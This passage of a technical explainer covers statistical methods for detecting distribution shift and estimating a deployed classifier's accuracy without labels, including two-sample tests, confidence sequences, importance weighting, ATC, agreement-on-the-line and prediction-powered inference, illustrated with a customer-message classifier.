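| Raw pixels, KS with Bonferroni | 0.03 | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| Predicted class only, chi-squared | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Domain classifier, binomial | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| Untrained autoencoder, MMD | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.61 | not run |

(An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image and reconstructs it. Here its weights were random.)

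The model's own softmax outputs did best overall, and a company with a classifier already has them. Keeping only the predicted class lost much of the information. The domain classifier did badly on small samples, perhaps because half of the examples are used to train it.

These averages depend heavily on which shifts the experiment included. With the softmax outputs and 10,000 images, the KS tests detected the strongest noise in every trial but the weakest in only 10%. A company's own chance of noticing a shift may therefore differ from 0.79.

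Two of the shifts that Rabanser and colleagues detected were harmless. One was in COIL-100, a collection of photographs of 100 objects on a turntable. They used one half-turn as reference data and the other as target data. The tests detected the difference, but the classifier was just as accurate on the new angles. The other shift was between MNIST's standard training and test sets. These are supposed to be random samples from the same source, yet the tests detected a difference between them. The images that the domain classifier classified most confidently included many sixes, and the sixes in the training set leaned slightly further to the right. A KS test on the sixes gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, below the Bonferroni limit of 6.3 × 10⁻⁵.

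To separate harmful shifts from harmless ones, they suggest labelling the examples that the domain classifier most confidently assigns to the target data and measuring the model's accuracy on them. In their experiments, this required labels for 0.1% to 1% of the images and closely approximated the accuracy on the target data. I expect this estimate to be less reliable in other settings.

For example, the message company's most target-like messages are all long, so the classifier's accuracy is 70% on them but 80% on all the new messages. The check correctly detects harm but overestimates it. A random sample of target messages would give an unbiased estimate of accuracy.

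Later work has weakened the case for any one test. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) compared several tests on real, unsimulated shifts, with 50 target examples each. The test on softmax outputs detected a change of hospital in tissue images in 87% of trials, but the shift to a new copy of CIFAR-10 in only 12%. A domain classifier detected a change of hospital in heart-disease records in 98% of trials, and the new copy of CIFAR-10 in 4%. Testers can find out which test suits their data by creating shifts of a size that matters and counting how often each test detects them.

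### Reading the two results together

The company's tests of inputs and outputs can give four combinations of results. "Unchanged" here means only that the test found no significant change.

| Inputs | Outputs | What this suggests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | No shift large enough for these tests to detect | Whether the right answers have changed |
| Changed | Unchanged | The model treats the old and new inputs alike | Whether it should |
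| Changed | Changed | The shift affects the model's outputs | Whether the new outputs are right |
| Unchanged | Changed | The input test missed a shift, or the system has changed | Which of these happened |

The company's new rule about urgency belongs in the first row, because it changed neither log.

The meaning of the second row depends on what changed. If a hospital buys a new scanner that makes brighter images, a steady share of positive diagnoses is reassuring. If the hospital starts receiving patients from a region where the disease is three times as common, a steady share suggests that the model is missing cases.

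The third row includes the change of contact form. Perhaps customers with urgent problems write more, and the rise in urgent outputs is correct. We can't determine this from the logs, but we could with a few hundred labels.

A fixed model's output distribution can change only if its input distribution does, so the fourth row needs an explanation. The company may have missed a shift in the inputs because it compared message lengths when the topics had changed. Or the model may not be fixed, because someone updated it, moved the threshold for "urgent" or altered a step that prepares the text. To check, the company can run stored reference messages through the current system. If the outputs differ from the stored ones, the system has changed. If they match, the remaining explanations are a missed shift in the inputs or a false alarm about the outputs. A language model that picks its words partly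 at random can give different answers to the same prompt even when the system hasn't changed, so the tester has to run each prompt several times and compare the distributions of the answers.

### A significant change can be harmless

With enough data, a test will detect differences that don't matter. Suppose 50.0% of a million reference inputs are short, and 50.3% of a million target inputs. The standard error of the difference is √(2 × 0.25 / 1,000,000), or 0.07 percentage points, so

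z = 0.3 / 0.0707 ≈ 4.2

A z this large would occur by chance about once in 40,000 comparisons. Yet if the model's accuracy is 95% on short inputs and 70% on long ones, the shift raises its overall accuracy by less than 0.08 points. The p-value shows only that the difference is real, so the tester should also report its size, here 0.3 points with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.16 to 0.44.

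*Discovering Distribution Shifts using Latent Space Representations* (Betthauser, Chajewska et al., 2022) proposes two ways to decide how large a distance between embeddings is too large. The first compares the distance with those between random subsamples of the reference data, which show how much variation is normal. The second adds increasing noise to the reference embeddings until they fail a performance test, such as keeping at least 80% of their nearest neighbours. The limit is the largest distance at which they still pass.

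The second method connects the limit to performance, but a distance measures only the size of a shift, not its direction. If the share of short messages rises from 80% to 95%, the PSI is 0.23 and accuracy rises to almost 94%. If the share falls from 80% to 58%, the PSI is also 0.23, but accuracy falls to 84.5%, which is below the company's pass mark.

### Testing repeatedly over time

A company that monitors its model will repeat these tests, perhaps every week. If it tests new data each week at the 5% level and nothing has changed, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%. Pooling each week's data with the earlier data doesn't solve the problem. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated this with a standard confidence bound that was wrong 10% of the time at any single sample size.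 When they recalculated the bound as data arrived, the share of runs in which it had been wrong at least once soon passed 10%.

A Bonferroni correction can cover an unlimited number of tests by giving test number i a level of 6 × 0.05 / (π²i²), since these levels add up to 5%. But the first test has a level of 3%, the tenth 0.03% and the fifty-second 0.001%, so the monitor gets steadily less sensitive. Podkopaev and Ramdas instead use a confidence sequence, a series of bounds that are all correct at once with a chosen probability. The tester can check the results after every example and stop at any time without raising the risk of a false alarm.

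A correct test will also detect ordinary variation, such as the difference between December and June messages that recurs every year. To account for this, the company can compare each December with the previous one, or check whether this week's distance from the reference data is unusual compared with the distances in earlier weeks when the model worked well.

### Tracking errors with a few labels

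Since a shift may be harmless, and harm may occur without a visible shift, it makes sense to test for harm directly. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, argue for keeping the two questions apart. They cite a review which found that only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for monitoring after release. One of their tests has the null hypothesis that the data distribution is the same as before. Another has the null hypothesis that performance M has fallen by no more than a margin τ:

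H₀: M_before − M_after ≤ τ

Doctors would set τ at the smallest loss that matters for patients. The second test needs labels, which in medicine are often late or expensive. Dolin and colleagues suggest choosing the most informative cases to label, and list this as an area for research. Their proposal covers models that predict or diagnose, but not language models.

In their diagram, the test for lost performance comes after a significant change in the data. A company that followed this order using only its unlabelled logs would never test performance after a change of rule, so it should label a small random sample on a schedule, whether or not the logs show a change.

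The choice of null hypothesis also matters, because failing to find a loss of accuracy in a small sample is little evidence that the model is still good. To show that accuracy is above 85%, the company has to make "accuracy is at most 85%" the null hypothesis and reject it. If the true accuracy is 90%, a one-sided test at the 5% level needs about 280 labels to have an 80% chance of rejecting it.

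Podkopaev and Ramdas combine a tolerance for small losses with continuous monitoring. Their method works with any bounded measure of loss, of which the error rate is the simplest:

1. From labelled reference data, calculate an upper confidence bound U on the reference error rate.
2. Choose a tolerance ε, such as five percentage points.
3. After each new target label, calculate a lower confidence bound L on the target error rate, using a confidence sequence.
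4. Raise an alarm when L > U + ε.

If the error rate never rises by more than ε, the chance of ever raising an alarm is at most a level the tester chooses, such as 5%. The method doesn't assume covariate shift or label shift, so it can also detect a change in the right answers.

In one of their simulations, 1,000 reference examples put U about 2.5 points above the measured error rate. For the message classifier, with an error rate of 10%, the alarm would then sound only if L exceeded 17.5%. If the true error rate rose to 20%, an ordinary bound for a single check would pass 17.5% after about 1,000 labels. At 26%, the rate after the change of rule, it would take about 100. A confidence sequence would need more labels in both cases. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) gives a similar result for a related method, in which the expected delay is shorter when a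 shift raises the model's loss more.

When the distribution keeps changing, the method tracks the average error rate since monitoring began, so a long period of low error can obscure a recent increase. Suppose the classifier has an error rate of 10% over the first 1,000 labels and 26% after that. The average doesn't reach 17.5% until almost 900 labels later. To address this, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every time point and raising an alarm when any of the tests does. This gives a weaker guarantee: false alarms will eventually happen, but the average time to one is at least 1/δ steps, where δ is the level of each test. For an average of at least 10,000 labels before a false alarm, δ has to be 0.0001.

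They also tested the method on MNIST digits with several kinds of corruption, using a tolerance of ten points. Moving the digit within the image was the only corruption that consistently harmed a small network, though a tester judging by eye would arguably have rated it the mildest.

### Disagreement between models

Even without labels, a tester can look for signs that the reference data do not determine the answers on the target inputs. Ginsberg and colleagues do this with a test called Detectron, which trains new classifiers to agree with the original on the reference data and disagree with it as much as possible on the target inputs. Training gives more weight to one more agreement on the reference data than to disagreement on the entire target sample, so a new classifier should disagree only where this does not reduce its agreement on the reference data. If the target inputs resemble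 the reference inputs, the new classifiers can rarely disagree without losing some of that agreement. If the target inputs are unfamiliar, many classifiers fit the reference data equally well but give different answers on the target data, which is a reason to trust the original less.

The classifiers can disagree even on familiar inputs, so Detectron repeats the procedure about 100 times with fresh reference inputs in place of the target inputs. It reports a shift if the disagreement on the target inputs is higher than in 95% of those runs. A variant uses the entropy of the classifiers' combined predictions, a measure of how uncertain they are. With 50 target examples, this variant detected the new copy of CIFAR-10 in 92% of trials and both changes of hospital in all trials. With ten, it detected the change of hospital in tissue images in 97% of trials, the change of hospital in heart-disease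 records in 45% and the new copy of CIFAR-10 in 35%.

All three shifts lowered accuracy, so these results do not show whether Detectron ignores harmless shifts. Detectron also needs the training data and has to train many classifiers. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) addresses both problems with a method called D3M. It uses a model whose last layer gives a range of plausible scores for each class instead of a single score. For each batch of inputs, D3M draws many sets of predictions from those ranges and finds the set that disagrees most with the model's usual predictions. It raises an alarm if that disagreement is higher than in, say, 95% of batches of reference data. After release, D3M needs neither training data nor retraining. Nguyen and colleagues prove that it detects harmful shifts and resists false alarms from harmless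 ones, under certain assumptions about the shift and the right answers. D3M is easier to build in from the start, because a finished model without such a last layer would need a new one.

*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) describes another approach, in which Amoukou and colleagues (2024) train a second model to estimate the first model's errors, then monitor those estimates.

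These label-free methods all calculate their alarms from the inputs and from models fitted to old answers, so they would also miss the company's rule change.

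## Estimating accuracy on new inputs without labels

Researchers have developed many ways to estimate accuracy from labelled reference data and unlabelled target inputs. All of them must assume something about the shift, because the same two datasets can be consistent with different target accuracies.

### Why every estimate needs an assumption

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, prove that a tester can work out an arbitrary classifier's target accuracy only if P(x, y) in the reference setting, P(x) in the target setting, and the assumptions about the shift together leave exactly one possible P(y|x) for the target data. Even a tester with unlimited data, who knows both distributions exactly, still needs those assumptions.

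If only one P(y|x) fits what the tester knows, the tester can calculate accuracy from it. If two fit, they differ on some inputs. Suppose there are two classes, 0 and 1, and a classifier answers 0 wherever the first candidate gives class 1 a higher probability than the second does, and answers 1 wherever it gives class 1 a lower probability. This classifier is wrong more often under the first candidate than under the second. Since both candidates fit what the tester knows, the tester can't determine which error rate is correct.

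One example is the crude model that diagnoses a disease in everyone with a fever. In the reference data, 10% of patients are sick, 12.5% have a fever and the model is right 93.5% of the time. The task is to estimate its accuracy on the target data, where 27.5% have a fever.

- Under covariate shift, a patient with a fever still has a 64% chance of being sick, and a patient without one still has a 97.7% chance of being healthy. Accuracy is 0.275 × 64% + 0.725 × 97.7% = 88.4%.
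- Under label shift, 80% of sick patients and 5% of healthy ones still have a fever, so 30% of patients must be sick. Accuracy is then 90.5%.
- If the extra fevers come from a flu epidemic and the disease is no more common than before, neither assumption holds. Accuracy is 78.5%, because 19.5% of all patients are now healthy people with a fever.

Knowing about the epidemic lets a doctor choose between these figures, which a statistician can't do from the fever records alone, however many there are.

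Garg and colleagues make the same point with two overlapping bell curves, one for each class. They state that the covariate-shift and label-shift errors differ for every classifier, but this is slightly overstated because a term in their derivation has the wrong sign. With the sign corrected, the two errors can be equal, for example when the classes are equally common in the reference data and the classifier divides them at the midpoint. Their conclusion still holds, because a method that has to work for every classifier can't rely on such coincidences.

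### Covariate shift: weighting the reference data

If P(y|x) has stayed the same, then so has a(x), the chance that the model is right on input x. Only the mix of inputs has changed, and the tester can correct for that:

target accuracy = Σ P_target(x) · a(x) = Σ P_reference(x) · w(x) · a(x), where w(x) = P_target(x) / P_reference(x)

The last sum averages over the reference data, for which the tester has labels. The importance weight w(x) makes an example count more if inputs like it have become more common.

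When the message company's customers started to write longer messages, the share of short ones fell from 80% to 40%. Short messages therefore get a weight of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, and long ones 0.6/0.2 = 3. Of 1,000 reference messages, the classifier was right on 760 of the 800 short ones and 140 of the 200 long ones. The estimate is

(760 × 0.5 + 140 × 3) / 1,000 = 80%

which is the true accuracy after the change of form.

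For whole messages or images, the tester rarely knows P(x), but a domain classifier can supply the weights. If it trains on equal numbers of reference and target inputs, and d(x) is its probability that x comes from the target data, then ideally

d(x) = P_target(x) / (P_target(x) + P_reference(x)), so w(x) = d(x) / (1 − d(x))

For a short message, d is 0.4/1.2, or one third, which gives the weight of 0.5. For a long one, it is three quarters, which gives a weight of 3. These probabilities have to be accurate, especially near 1, where a small error changes the weight a lot. A probability of 98% gives a weight of 49, and 99% gives 99.

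Weighting also costs precision. A standard approximation for the number of unweighted examples that would carry the same information is

n_effective = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

For the 1,000 messages, the effective number of examples is 1,000² / (800 × 0.5² + 200 × 3²) = 500. The estimate's 95% margin is about ±4 percentage points, slightly wider than 500 examples would normally give, because results vary most on the long messages, which have the most weight. If only 10 of the 1,000 reference messages had been long, the effective number would be 28. Testers often cap the largest weights, which narrows the margin but pulls the estimate towards the reference mix.

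The method works only if every kind of target input also occurs in the reference data. If the reference data contain no long messages, for example, no weighting can correct for their absence.

This condition can fail because of a trivial change in the inputs. Suppose the company added a digit to its order numbers this year. A domain classifier could then distinguish nearly every new message from the old ones, and the weights would become extremely large, although order numbers have nothing to do with urgency. The company can instead calculate the weights from a summary h(x), such as length and topic. Garg and colleagues allow this if h(x) contains all the information in x about the right answer. The urgency classifier's accuracy at each value of h(x) must also stay the same, and it might not if the extra digit affects the classifier's predictions.

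A second model can protect against bad weights. Let c be 1 when the classifier is right on an example and 0 when it is wrong, and let g(x) be a prediction of c. The doubly robust estimate, which *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* uses as its starting point, is

average of g(x) over the target inputs + average of w(x) · (c − g(x)) over the reference data

The doubly robust estimate averages the predicted accuracy, g, over the new inputs, then adds a second term, the weighted average of the actual accuracy minus g on the labeled inputs. The estimate is correct on average if either the weights or the predictions are correct. Suppose 80% of the labeled messages are short but only 40% of the new ones are, so the weights are 0.5 for short messages and 3 for long ones. If g is 90% for short messages and 80% for long ones, when the truth is 95% and 70%, its average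 over the new messages is 84%. The second term is 0.8 × 0.5 × 5 points − 0.2 × 3 × 10 points, or −4 points, which brings the estimate to the true accuracy of 80%.

### Variables that the text does not reveal

Weights can correct only for differences that appear in the tester's data. *Omitted Variable Bias* describes two ways a language model can miss a variable. The variable may be outside the text, such as who wrote or labelled the text. Or it may be something a human reader could find in the text, but that the model loses when it turns the text into a list of numbers.

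The paper gives a limit on how far the doubly robust estimate can then be from the true average loss. If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, the limit is

|error of the estimate| ≤ ρ · C_Y · C_D · σ · ν

The tester can calculate σ and ν. The first is the typical (root mean square) difference between the loss on an example and its predicted loss, and the second is the root mean square weight. The other three terms describe the omitted variables:

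- C_Y² is the share of the unexplained variation in the loss that they would explain.
- C_D² is the proportion by which they would increase the mean squared weight.
- ρ is the strength of the correlation between their effect on the predicted loss and their effect on the weights.

If the classifier marks every message that asks "Where is my parcel now?" as routine, its accuracy on these messages falls from 80% to 50% when the share that concern medicine rises from 20% to 50%. All the weights are 1 because the messages have the same text, so the estimate stays at 80%, which is 30 points too high. Here σ is 0.4 and ν is 1. C_Y is 1 because knowing the parcel's contents would explain all the errors. Weights that used the contents would be 2.5 for medicine and 0.625 for other parcels. Their mean square would be 1.5625 instead of 1, so C_D is √0.5625, or 0.75. With ρ at 1, the limit is 0.75 × 0.4,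 or 30 points, which equals the estimate's error.

The company wouldn't know C_Y, C_D or ρ, because calculating them requires the missing variable. It could estimate plausible values by leaving out a variable it does have, such as topic, and seeing how much that matters. For the estimate of 80% after the change of form, σ · ν is 0.4. If C_Y² and C_D² are at most 0.1 each, the error is at most 4 points, so accuracy is between 76% and 84% before allowing for chance. This range depends on the guess that neither value exceeds 0.1. If the company later gets some target labels, it can use them to work out how strong the omitted variables must have been.

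The limit also assumes that the shift would be an ordinary covariate shift if the tester could see every relevant variable, and that the reference data cover every combination of those variables in the target data. The company's new rule about urgency breaks the second assumption, because no reference message was labeled under that rule.

### Label shift: inverting the confusion matrix

Label shift leaves P(x|y) unchanged, so the model's error rates within each class stay the same. Only the class proportions are unknown, and the tester can estimate them from the model's outputs.

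Suppose a diagnostic model detects 90% of sick patients (its sensitivity, s) and wrongly flags 10% of healthy ones (its false positive rate, f). If a share π of patients are sick, the share that it flags is

q = s · π + f · (1 − π), so π = (q − f) / (s − f)

If the model flags 42% of the target patients, then π = (0.42 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10), or 40%. This model is right on 90% of sick patients and 90% of healthy ones, so its accuracy is 90% whatever the mix. But if 10% of the reference patients were sick, the chance that a flagged patient is sick rises from 50% among the reference patients to 86% among the target patients.

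With more classes, s and f become a confusion matrix C, where C_ij is the share of class j that the model assigns to class i. The outputs have the distribution q = Cπ, and the tester solves for π by inverting C. Lipton, Wang and Smola introduced this method for black-box models in 2018. As before, dividing each class's new share by its old one gives importance weights for the labelled reference examples.

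This method is less reliable for weaker models. With s at 90% and f at 10%, a two-point error in q causes a 2.5-point error in π. With s at 60% and f at 40%, it causes a ten-point error. If s equals f, the outputs contain no information about the disease and the method fails.

An alternative that Garg and colleagues describe uses the model's probabilities instead of its final answers. It chooses class weights w_y to maximise the average, over the target inputs, of

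log Σ w_y · P_reference(y|x)

under the condition that Σ w_y · P_reference(y) = 1. This uses more of the information in the outputs, but the probabilities have to be accurate on the reference data.

The data can sometimes rule out label shift. If the diagnostic model flags only 5% of the patients, the formula gives a negative share of sick patients, which can't happen under label shift if the samples are large. More generally, the tester can weight the reference examples by class and run a two-sample test against the target inputs. If the weighted examples don't match the target inputs, something other than the class proportions has changed. But a good match doesn't prove label shift, because covariate shift allows any change in the mix of inputs and so fits the same data. A tester who can't decide between the two assumptions should report both estimates, such as the 88.4% and 90.5% for the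 fever model.

### Estimates from the model's confidence

Many classifiers give a confidence with each answer. Several methods use it to estimate accuracy without assuming either covariate shift or label shift, but they still make an assumption about how the model's confidence behaves.

Garg and colleagues' own method, average thresholded confidence (ATC), has three steps:

1. Give each labelled reference example a score, such as the model's confidence in its answer.
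2. Find the threshold at which the share of reference examples with a lower score equals the error rate.
3. Estimate the target error rate as the share of target inputs that score below the same threshold.

Suppose the message classifier has a confidence of 95% on short messages, 80% on half of the long ones and 60% on the other half, and its accuracy matches its confidence in each case. Its error rate on the reference messages is 10%. Since 10% of those messages have a confidence of 60%, any threshold between 60% and 80% puts a share of them equal to the error rate below it. After the change of form, 30% of messages have a confidence of 60%, so ATC estimates an accuracy of 70%, while the true accuracy is 80%.

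ATC in effect counts the model as right on every message above the threshold and wrong on every message below it. In the reference data, these mistakes cancel out, because the model is wrong on 6% of messages that are above the threshold and right on 6% that are below it. In the target data, these shares are 8% and 18% of all messages, which is why the estimate is ten points too low. ATC is accurate only if the two shares stay equal.

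A simpler method is difference of confidences (DoC). In the form that Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, give, it subtracts the fall in average confidence from the reference accuracy:

estimate = reference accuracy − (average confidence on reference data − average confidence on target data)

For the message classifier, average confidence falls from 90% to 80%, and DoC correctly estimates 80% accuracy because the classifier stays perfectly calibrated. Real networks often become overconfident on unfamiliar data, and then DoC overestimates accuracy. ATC doesn't need calibrated confidence, as long as the number of wrong predictions it counts as correct matches the number of correct predictions it counts as wrong.

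Garg and colleagues compared methods on image and text classifiers from before 2020, so the results are now mostly of historical interest. Before estimating accuracy, they recalibrated each model's confidence on reference data. The table gives the average absolute error of the accuracy estimates, in percentage points.

| Shift | Weighting by confidence | DoC | Disagreement of two models | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
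| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.50 | 5.76 | 6.23 | 0.80 |
| ImageNet, artificial corruption | 10.12 | 7.90 | 6.32 | 4.89 |
| Nonliving-26, familiar subpopulations | 17.17 | 15.58 | 16.63 | 10.26 |
| Nonliving-26, unseen subpopulations | 31.53 | 29.31 | 29.56 | 18.26 |

(The first method calculates importance weights from confidence alone. The third trains two models on the same data with different random settings and uses the share of target inputs on which they disagree as the error rate. ATC here uses the entropy of all the class probabilities as its score.)

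Nonliving-26 groups kinds of object into broad classes. In the last row, the target images show kinds of object that belong to those classes but were missing from the training data. ATC still did best, but its estimates were typically 18 points off, which makes them of little use for checking whether a model meets a pass mark of 85%. A company would have a similar problem if its customers started writing about an entirely new kind of product.

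Garg and colleagues also studied a toy problem in which ATC provably works. Each input has one feature that fully determines the right answer and one spurious feature. If a classifier relies partly on the spurious feature, its accuracy falls when that feature stops correlating with the right answer, and ATC correctly estimates the lower accuracy. But the proof requires the first feature to keep the same distribution within each class. If that feature's largest values disappear from the target data, ATC overestimates accuracy.

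### Agreement between models

A tester who has several models for the same task can also estimate target accuracy from how often the models agree. Earlier work had found that, for many shifts, a straight line relates models' target accuracy to their reference accuracy. In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) found that the same line often relates how frequently pairs of neural networks give the same answer on target and reference data. The tester can then fit the line to agreement rates, which don't require target labels, and use it to estimate each model's target accuracy from its reference accuracy.

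Their method first converts each share A to z = Φ⁻¹(A), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, because the points then lie closer to a line. It has four steps:

1. For each pair of models, measure agreement on the reference inputs and on the target inputs.
2. Fit a line to the converted values, with slope a and intercept b.
3. Check that the points lie close to the line.
4. Convert the chosen model's reference accuracy, apply the line and convert back.

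For a new copy of the CIFAR-10 dataset, the agreement line had a slope of 0.857 and an intercept of −0.205. A model with 95% reference accuracy has z = 1.645, so its predicted z on the new copy is 0.857 × 1.645 − 0.205 = 1.205, which corresponds to 88.6% accuracy. The line fitted to the actual accuracies gives 87.9%.

A refined version also uses the chosen model's own agreement with the others. Let z₁ and z₂ be the converted reference accuracies of two models and u their converted agreement, with a prime for the same quantities on the target data. If accuracy and agreement share a line, then

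½(z₁′ + z₂′) = u′ + a · (½(z₁ + z₂) − u)

Every quantity on the right-hand side is known, and each pair of models gives one such equation. With three or more models, the tester can solve for each model's accuracy.

The refined version's accuracy estimates were off by an average of 1.11 percentage points on the copy of CIFAR-10 and 2.06 on ImageNet-V2, where ATC did better with 1.14. On tissue images from a new hospital, the plotted points were widely scattered around the line, and the average error was 5.47 percentage points, though ATC's was 11.93. A tester can see this scatter without labels, so it gives some warning of when the method is unreliable.

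The warning doesn't always appear when the estimate is wrong. When the message company changes its rule about urgency, the inputs stay the same, so any two models agree exactly as often as before. The points lie on a perfect line with slope 1 and intercept 0, and the estimate stays at 80% while accuracy falls to 74%. Baek and colleagues observed the link between agreement and accuracy in existing benchmarks, and don't claim that it holds for every shift. The link also seems specific to neural networks, because the slopes for agreement and accuracy differed in other model families, such as random forests.

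A company with only one model can estimate its accuracy using copies saved during training. These estimates were off by an average of 2.19 percentage points for a CIFAR-10 network and 3.61 for an ImageNet network, each tested on a new version of its dataset.

### How the methods compare on more kinds of shift

Most of these tests used a few familiar image collections. Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ODP-Bench*, ran ten methods on 1,444 trained models and 29 target datasets. For each dataset, they ranked the models by a method's score and by true accuracy, and compared the two rankings with Spearman's rank correlation:

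1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. The correlation is 1 if the rankings are the same and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. They counted a method as effective on a dataset if its correlation was above 0.7.

| Dataset | What changed | ATC | DoC | Agreement | Effective methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Artificial corruption | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 9 of 10 |
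| ImageNet-C | Artificial corruption | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.93 | 4 of 10 |
| NICO++ | Backgrounds | 0.97 | 0.74 | 0.93 | 9 of 10 |
| ImageNet-V2 | New copy | 0.99 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 5 of 10 |
| iWildCam | New camera traps | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0 of 10 |
| Camelyon17 | New hospital | 0.30 | −0.51 | −0.64 | 2 of 10 |
| CelebA | Only blond men | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0 of 10 |
| CheXpert | Only sick women | 0.05 | −0.75 | −0.53 | 1 of 10 |

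According to the benchmark paper, current methods work on artificial corruption but generally fail on natural shifts. The individual results are more mixed. Only four methods were effective on ImageNet-C, where the test used the most severe level of corruption, while nine were effective on the natural background changes in NICO++. The paper suggests that NICO++ is easier because its shift is mostly covariate shift.

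The clearest failures involved spurious features. In the CelebA training photographs, most people with blond hair are women, so models learn to use a person's sex as a clue to hair colour. They then classify blond men as not blond, with high confidence. A method that takes confidence as a sign of accuracy therefore estimates high accuracy on the inputs these models classify worst. To check this explanation, the benchmark tested five methods separately on each class of another dataset, PACS, where the groups have no strong spurious feature. The average correlations were between 0.64 and 0.79.

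A method can have a high rank correlation even when its accuracy estimates are far off. If it overestimates every model's accuracy by 20 points, it still ranks them perfectly. These results are more useful to a company choosing between models than to one that needs to know whether its model meets a required accuracy. Also, only two of the 29 datasets contain text. On those two, ATC reached rank correlations of 0.75 and 0.81, and agreement reached 0.81 and 0.82.

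Deng and colleagues keep the two tasks apart, estimating one model's accuracy on many datasets and ranking many models on one dataset. For both, they favour a score that rewards a model for confident answers and for spreading its answers over the classes. They put the class probabilities for n inputs and k classes in a matrix P, and calculate

‖P‖* / √(min(n, k) · n)

where ‖P‖* is the nuclear norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values. With two classes, the score is 1 if the model is certain of every answer and uses both classes equally. It is 0.71 if the model is certain that everything belongs to one class, and 0.5 if it always gives each class 50%. Such a score is not an accuracy, so the tester needs other labelled datasets to learn how the two are related. It can also mislead when one class really is rare, and Deng and colleagues acknowledge limits under severe imbalance.

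They found this score the most robust of the twelve they tried. But in ODP-Bench, its rank correlation on ImageNet-V2 was only 0.26, compared with 0.99 for ATC. Because these results conflict, it makes sense for a tester to try the methods on past shifts that now have labels and keep the one that would have worked.

### A second opinion from a foundation model

All the confidence methods so far rely on the model under test, so they share its blind spots. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adds a general-purpose model trained on much more varied data, mainly CLIP, which measures how well an image matches a written description.

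The FRAP method turns CLIP's matches into class probabilities and adjusts their sharpness so that they resemble the tested model's probabilities as closely as possible. For each image, it then averages the two models' probabilities, giving more weight to the more confident model, and uses the result in place of the missing label. FRAP scores each image by how well the tested model's answer fits this substitute, then applies a threshold from the reference data to the scores, as ATC does.

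Across 18 groups of image datasets, FRAP with CLIP estimated accuracy with an average error of 6.53 points, compared with 6.72 for the best earlier method and about 8.5 for ATC. It had the lowest error on six of the groups. On natural shifts from CIFAR-10, its error was 2.14 points, compared with 7.04 for the best earlier method. On handwritten digits, its error was 12.42 points, while DoC's was 1.96.

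CLIP helps, but much of FRAP's performance comes from the threshold and the tested model's own probabilities. When Li and colleagues replaced CLIP's output with random numbers, the average error rose only to 8.10 points, still slightly better than ATC. The error was 10.32 points when they treated CLIP's answers as the correct labels. They leave open how to choose the general model and have not yet extended the method to text.

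A general model can also make the same errors as the tested model, or use a different definition of the right answer. If the message company used a large language model to identify urgent messages, the answers would reflect the new rule only if the prompt included it.

### Adding a small labelled sample

If the company labels even a few hundred randomly chosen target messages, it no longer has to assume anything about the shift. It could simply report the classifier's accuracy on that sample. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines the sample with the unlabelled data:

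estimate = average of g(x) over the unlabelled target inputs + average of (c − g(x)) over the labelled target sample

As before, c is 1 if the classifier is right and 0 if it is wrong, and g(x) is a guess at c from any source. The formula resembles the doubly robust estimate, but the correction now comes from target data and needs no weights. If the guesses are too high on average, the second term subtracts the same amount.

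Suppose the company uses the reference accuracy for each length as its guess, 95% for short messages and 70% for long ones. After the change of rule, these guesses still average 80%. But accuracy on long messages, which make up 60% of the sample, has fallen from 70% to 60%, so the second term averages 0.6 × −10, or −6 points. The estimate is 74%, which is correct. With 400 labels, the 95% interval runs from about 70% to 78%, so the company can tell that accuracy is no longer 80%.

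Good guesses also make the estimate more precise than the labels alone. With N unlabelled inputs and n labels, the 95% margin is about

1.96 × √( Var(g)/N + Var(c − g)/n )

Suppose that, before the change of rule, the company asks a large language model to judge the classifier's answers to 10,000 new messages, and the model marks 85% of them as right. Staff then label another 200 messages chosen at random. By their labels, the classifier is right on 160. The language model marks the classifier's answers as right on 172 and agrees with the staff on 180. The correction is (160 − 172)/200, or −6 points, so the estimated accuracy is 79%, with a margin of error of 4.4 points. The staff's labels alone give 80%, with a margin of 5.5 points. Staff would need to label about 320 messages to reach the smaller margin without the language model.

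The number of labels saved depends on how good the guesses are. If the guesses used only the average accuracy for each message length, 200 labels would give the same margin as about 220 without guesses. If the language model's answers differed from the staff's on many more messages, the margin could be wider than without the guesses. To prevent this, the company can multiply g by a factor between 0 and 1 in both terms of the estimate, and choose the factor that gives the smallest margin. A factor of 0 leaves just the accuracy on the labelled sample.

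## Testing with selected examples

A selected example is a test input that someone chose or wrote for a reason instead of drawing it at random from the input distribution. Selected examples help test rare inputs, because accuracy on a random sample mostly reflects common ones. If one message in 200 says that something is not urgent ("No rush, this isn't an emergency"), a random sample of 200 has a 37% chance of containing no such message (0.995²⁰⁰). A tester who suspects that the classifier reacts to the word "emergency" can write 200 of these messages in an afternoon.

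Selected examples can also isolate the cause of a failure, because a tester can write two messages that differ in a single word, while two messages from the log differ in many ways at once. However, the failure rate on selected examples is not the failure rate customers experience.

### Hand-written behavioural tests

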